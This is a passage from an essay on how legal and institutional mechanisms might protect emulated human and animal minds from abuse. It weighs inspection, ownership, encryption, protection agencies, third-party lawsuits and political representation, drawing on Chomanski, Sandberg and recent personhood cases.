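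Chomanski concludes that there is little solid evidence that ethics committees would protect emulations. One study he cites is very critical of the boards that review research on people, and several others report that there is no workable way to measure how well the boards do their job. His conclusion is fair, but there is equally little evidence that committees would fail. Regulators could start to find out by sending the same research proposal involving an emulated mouse to several committees and seeing whether they agree.

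A more general argument underlies these doubts. If ordinary people can't be trusted with power over an emulation, Chomanski asks, why trust the ordinary people who would write and enforce the rules? But this argument would count equally against having police or auditors, so it proves too much. An inspector can be useful without being a better person than the researcher, partly because she gains nothing from the experiment. If a laboratory would break its limits in 10% of studies, an inspector who catches only half of those violations still reduces the undetected ones to 5% of studies.

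The calculation fails if the laboratory pays the inspector or she hopes to work there later. Ignorance is harder to fix than self-interest. An honest inspector who doesn't realise that a mouse without leptin is always hungry will approve its cage.

### Ownership and encryption

Sandberg's remedy relies less on officials watching the laboratory. He proposes, in a passage that Chomanski quotes, that emulated people should have strict privacy and should own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, because the hardware is in a sense their body. He adds that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant machines might help.

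An emulated woman who owned her computer could hire and dismiss the technicians who maintain it. She would still depend on others for a building and electricity, but those suppliers would be easier to replace than a keeper, because many companies sell these things. Owning the computer would not protect her from a thief who copied her and ran the copy on his own machine, so the law would also have to forbid running her without her permission.

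The personhood laws are a serious obstacle because someone who isn't a legal person can't own a computer. AI Frontiers notes that these laws don't settle whether something that isn't a legal person could run a corporation, which is one. A company could therefore own the hardware while a simulated person directed the company. But somebody else would have to own its shares, and shareholders can usually replace a director.

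A simulated mouse can't direct a company or hire anyone, so it would need a trustee. Utah's pet trusts are a possible model. A trust could hold the mouse's computer and enough money to run it, and the trustee would have to spend the money on the mouse. This would protect a mouse whose owner wanted to provide for it, but it is unlikely to help one in a laboratory that needs its mice for pain research.

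Encryption also works differently for the two minds. In principle, a computer can process data without decrypting it, although this is now much slower than ordinary computing. If the woman or someone she trusts held the key, an operator running her encrypted emulation couldn't read her thoughts or make a precise change to her feelings. He could still switch her off, corrupt the file or start a second copy.

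Encrypting an emulated mouse would make it harder to protect, because its keeper would hold the key and an inspector could not see whether the mouse was in pain. A regulator could allow encryption of human-like minds but require that inspectors always be able to read animal-like ones.

Tamper-resistant hardware can help enforce protection. A chip might be designed to run an emulation only with permission, or to keep a record that the laboratory can't alter. It could also protect an emulated person from theft by preventing anyone from copying her off the chip. But that would rule out backups, so she would die if the chip broke. She may reasonably prefer to keep a backup with someone she trusts.

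### Competing protectors

Chomanski would let emulations choose among competing protection companies and switch if they were unhappy with one. He assumes that emulated people can earn money and would spend some of it on security. Each company would then have a reason to look for emulations whose current protector was failing, because they would be potential customers.

He proposes the same kind of competition between countries. Emulated people could choose their citizenship, and governments would offer them good protection in order to collect their taxes. Moving would be easier for them than for living people, since a file can be sent abroad in minutes.

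One advantage of the proposal over inspection is that the person who needs the protection decides whether it is good enough. But a protection agency can't sell her anything unless she can contact it and keep what she earns. It also can't get her out of a laboratory that refuses to release her unless a court orders it. These conditions require laws that someone enforces, so protection agencies can't replace a central authority, though they can improve on it.

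Many emulated people would also have little money. A new emulation starts with no savings unless the volunteer left her some. If her employer can run a thousand copies of a similar worker, wages may fall to roughly the cost of the hardware, leaving her nothing to pay an agency. The employer could also win the agency's loyalty by paying it more than she can. If a company edits its workers to be content, as in the story of Emma, they won't look for protection at all.

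Competition between countries can also weaken protection. Laboratories pay taxes too, and Chomanski worries in a footnote about a race to the bottom, in which governments narrow the definition of abuse to attract research. He says he isn't sure how to prevent it. Countries with strict rules could partly counter it by refusing to accept results from experiments that those rules forbid, for instance when a company applies to sell a drug.

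None of this works for animal-like minds, as Chomanski accepts, because they can't choose an agency or pay for one. A charity could hire an agency for an emulated mouse, but then the charity is the customer the agency has to satisfy, whether or not the mouse is better off. The same is true of a damaged human emulation who can no longer speak, and of an infant.

### Lawsuits by third parties

For animal-like minds, Chomanski suggests letting other people sue the keeper and keep part of the damages. The threat of lawsuits would deter abuse, and the reward would give people a reason to look for it.

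A laboratory that thinks only about money will obey if

$$d\times w\times D>B,$$

where $d$ is the chance that somebody discovers the abuse, $w$ the chance that the case succeeds, $D$ the damages and $B$ what the laboratory gains by the abuse. Suppose that leaving out virtual painkillers saves \$20,000, that the chance of discovery is 30% and that half of such cases succeed. Damages of \$100,000 give an expected penalty of \$15,000, so the laboratory saves money by letting the mice suffer. Damages of \$200,000 raise the penalty to \$30,000, and it no longer does.

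Higher damages also make abuse more profitable for the person who sues over it. If a plaintiff keeps 40% of \$200,000 in damages and has an even chance of winning, a lawsuit over one mouse in pain is worth \$40,000 to him on average. Chomanski recognises that plaintiffs would then have a financial interest in abuse taking place.

Software makes this problem worse than it would be with living animals. A technician could switch off a simulated mouse's painkiller on Friday and report the laboratory for it on Monday. If damages rise with the hours of pain, even an honest investigator would earn more by waiting to report. Excluding employees from the reward would remove much of the temptation, but they are also the people most likely to notice abuse.

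A fixed reward would be safer than a share of the damages. It could shrink for every day the finder waited to report. A record that nobody can alter should show who changed what and when. The rest of the damages could pay for the mouse's care. Chomanski suggests that companies selling liability insurance to laboratories might limit false claims. An insurer would have reason to investigate fraud and to charge careless laboratories more. But it also saves money when real abuse stays hidden, so it couldn't be the only inspector.

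A court must first agree to hear the case. In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 that five zoo elephants could not challenge their confinement "because an elephant is not a person", as the ABA Journal reports. The court observed that every similar petition by the Nonhuman Rights Project had failed, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons*. Two judges on New York's highest court dissented in favour of an elephant called Happy, but in January 2026 an appeal court in Hawaii sided with the majority view.

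Even humans can have trouble getting a court to hear a challenge to a personhood law. When the Nonhuman Rights Project and another plaintiff challenged Utah's in 2025, the State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that neither plaintiff had the right to sue. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

Chomanski's proposal needs only a law that lets people sue over a keeper's treatment of an emulation, whereas the elephants' lawyers wanted courts to recognise an animal's own right to liberty. A legislature could pass such a law without deciding that a mouse is a person, but the elephant cases suggest that judges won't allow these suits without one.

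Courts are also slow. According to inversecondemnation (2026), a law blog critical of the elephant cases, an appeal in Hawaii takes two to three years on average. For an emulated mouse running at a hundred times natural speed, a two-year appeal would last 200 years. A judge could order the laboratory to pause the mouse until the case was over, which isn't possible with an elephant. An emulated woman couldn't give evidence while paused, so she should be able to ask for a transfer to a neutral machine instead.

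### Political representation

Philosophers in the republican tradition would respond to Chomanski's distrust of officials by proposing democratic oversight. Citizens could challenge the rules and those who enforce them, so nobody would have unchecked power over an emulation. Chomanski doubts that voters would make the effort, since most know little about even much larger political questions and few would take the time to check whether an agency is protecting emulated mice.

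American legislators have shown little sympathy for artificial minds so far. Oklahoma's House passed its bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2, and Tennessee's House voted 93 to 2 for the definition that excludes software. But the votes are weak evidence of how people would view a copied brain, since the debates were about chatbots, corporate liability and the environment. Claggett told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human, and based his bill on the belief that God made humans in his own image. It isn't clear what that belief implies for a copy of a human brain that has the original person's memories.

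Experts are less certain than the legislators. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The question covered AI systems in general and measured what researchers expect, not how much anyone would care.

Giving emulated animals their own representatives would depend less on voters' interest. Chomanski cites a survey by the philosopher Pablo Magaña of ways to represent living animals in politics, and suspects that any method that works for them would also work for emulated animals. That is plausible, but it won't help emulated animals until someone shows that one of these methods works for living ones.

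Laws that give rights to rivers and forests are the nearest practical example. They often specify who may speak for a river, since a river, like a mouse, can't choose a lawyer. Liebman counts six countries and about fifty American municipalities with some such law, but notes that courts have hardly tested whether these laws are enforceable. A federal court struck down one city's ordinance. Such laws can also provoke a quick backlash. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, and three months later a state legislator proposed banning such rights for both rivers and AI.

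Political representation for simulated minds is open to abuse because the minds can be copied. AI Frontiers warns that one company could create huge numbers of digital voters. Votes for copies of emulated people would need some limit, or whoever owned the most computers could win elections. Animal-like minds wouldn't vote, but if their representatives had influence in proportion to the number of minds, a laboratory could increase that influence by running another thousand simulated mice. The representatives' influence should therefore not depend on how many minds are running.

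Britain has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops, and it could take on emulations without any change to who may vote. Advice would not be enough for a simulated mouse already in pain, so an independent commissioner could have the power to enter laboratories, read their records and order an immediate pause. The mice could not complain or vote the commissioner out if he neglected them, so the people allowed to sue laboratories should also be able to sue him.
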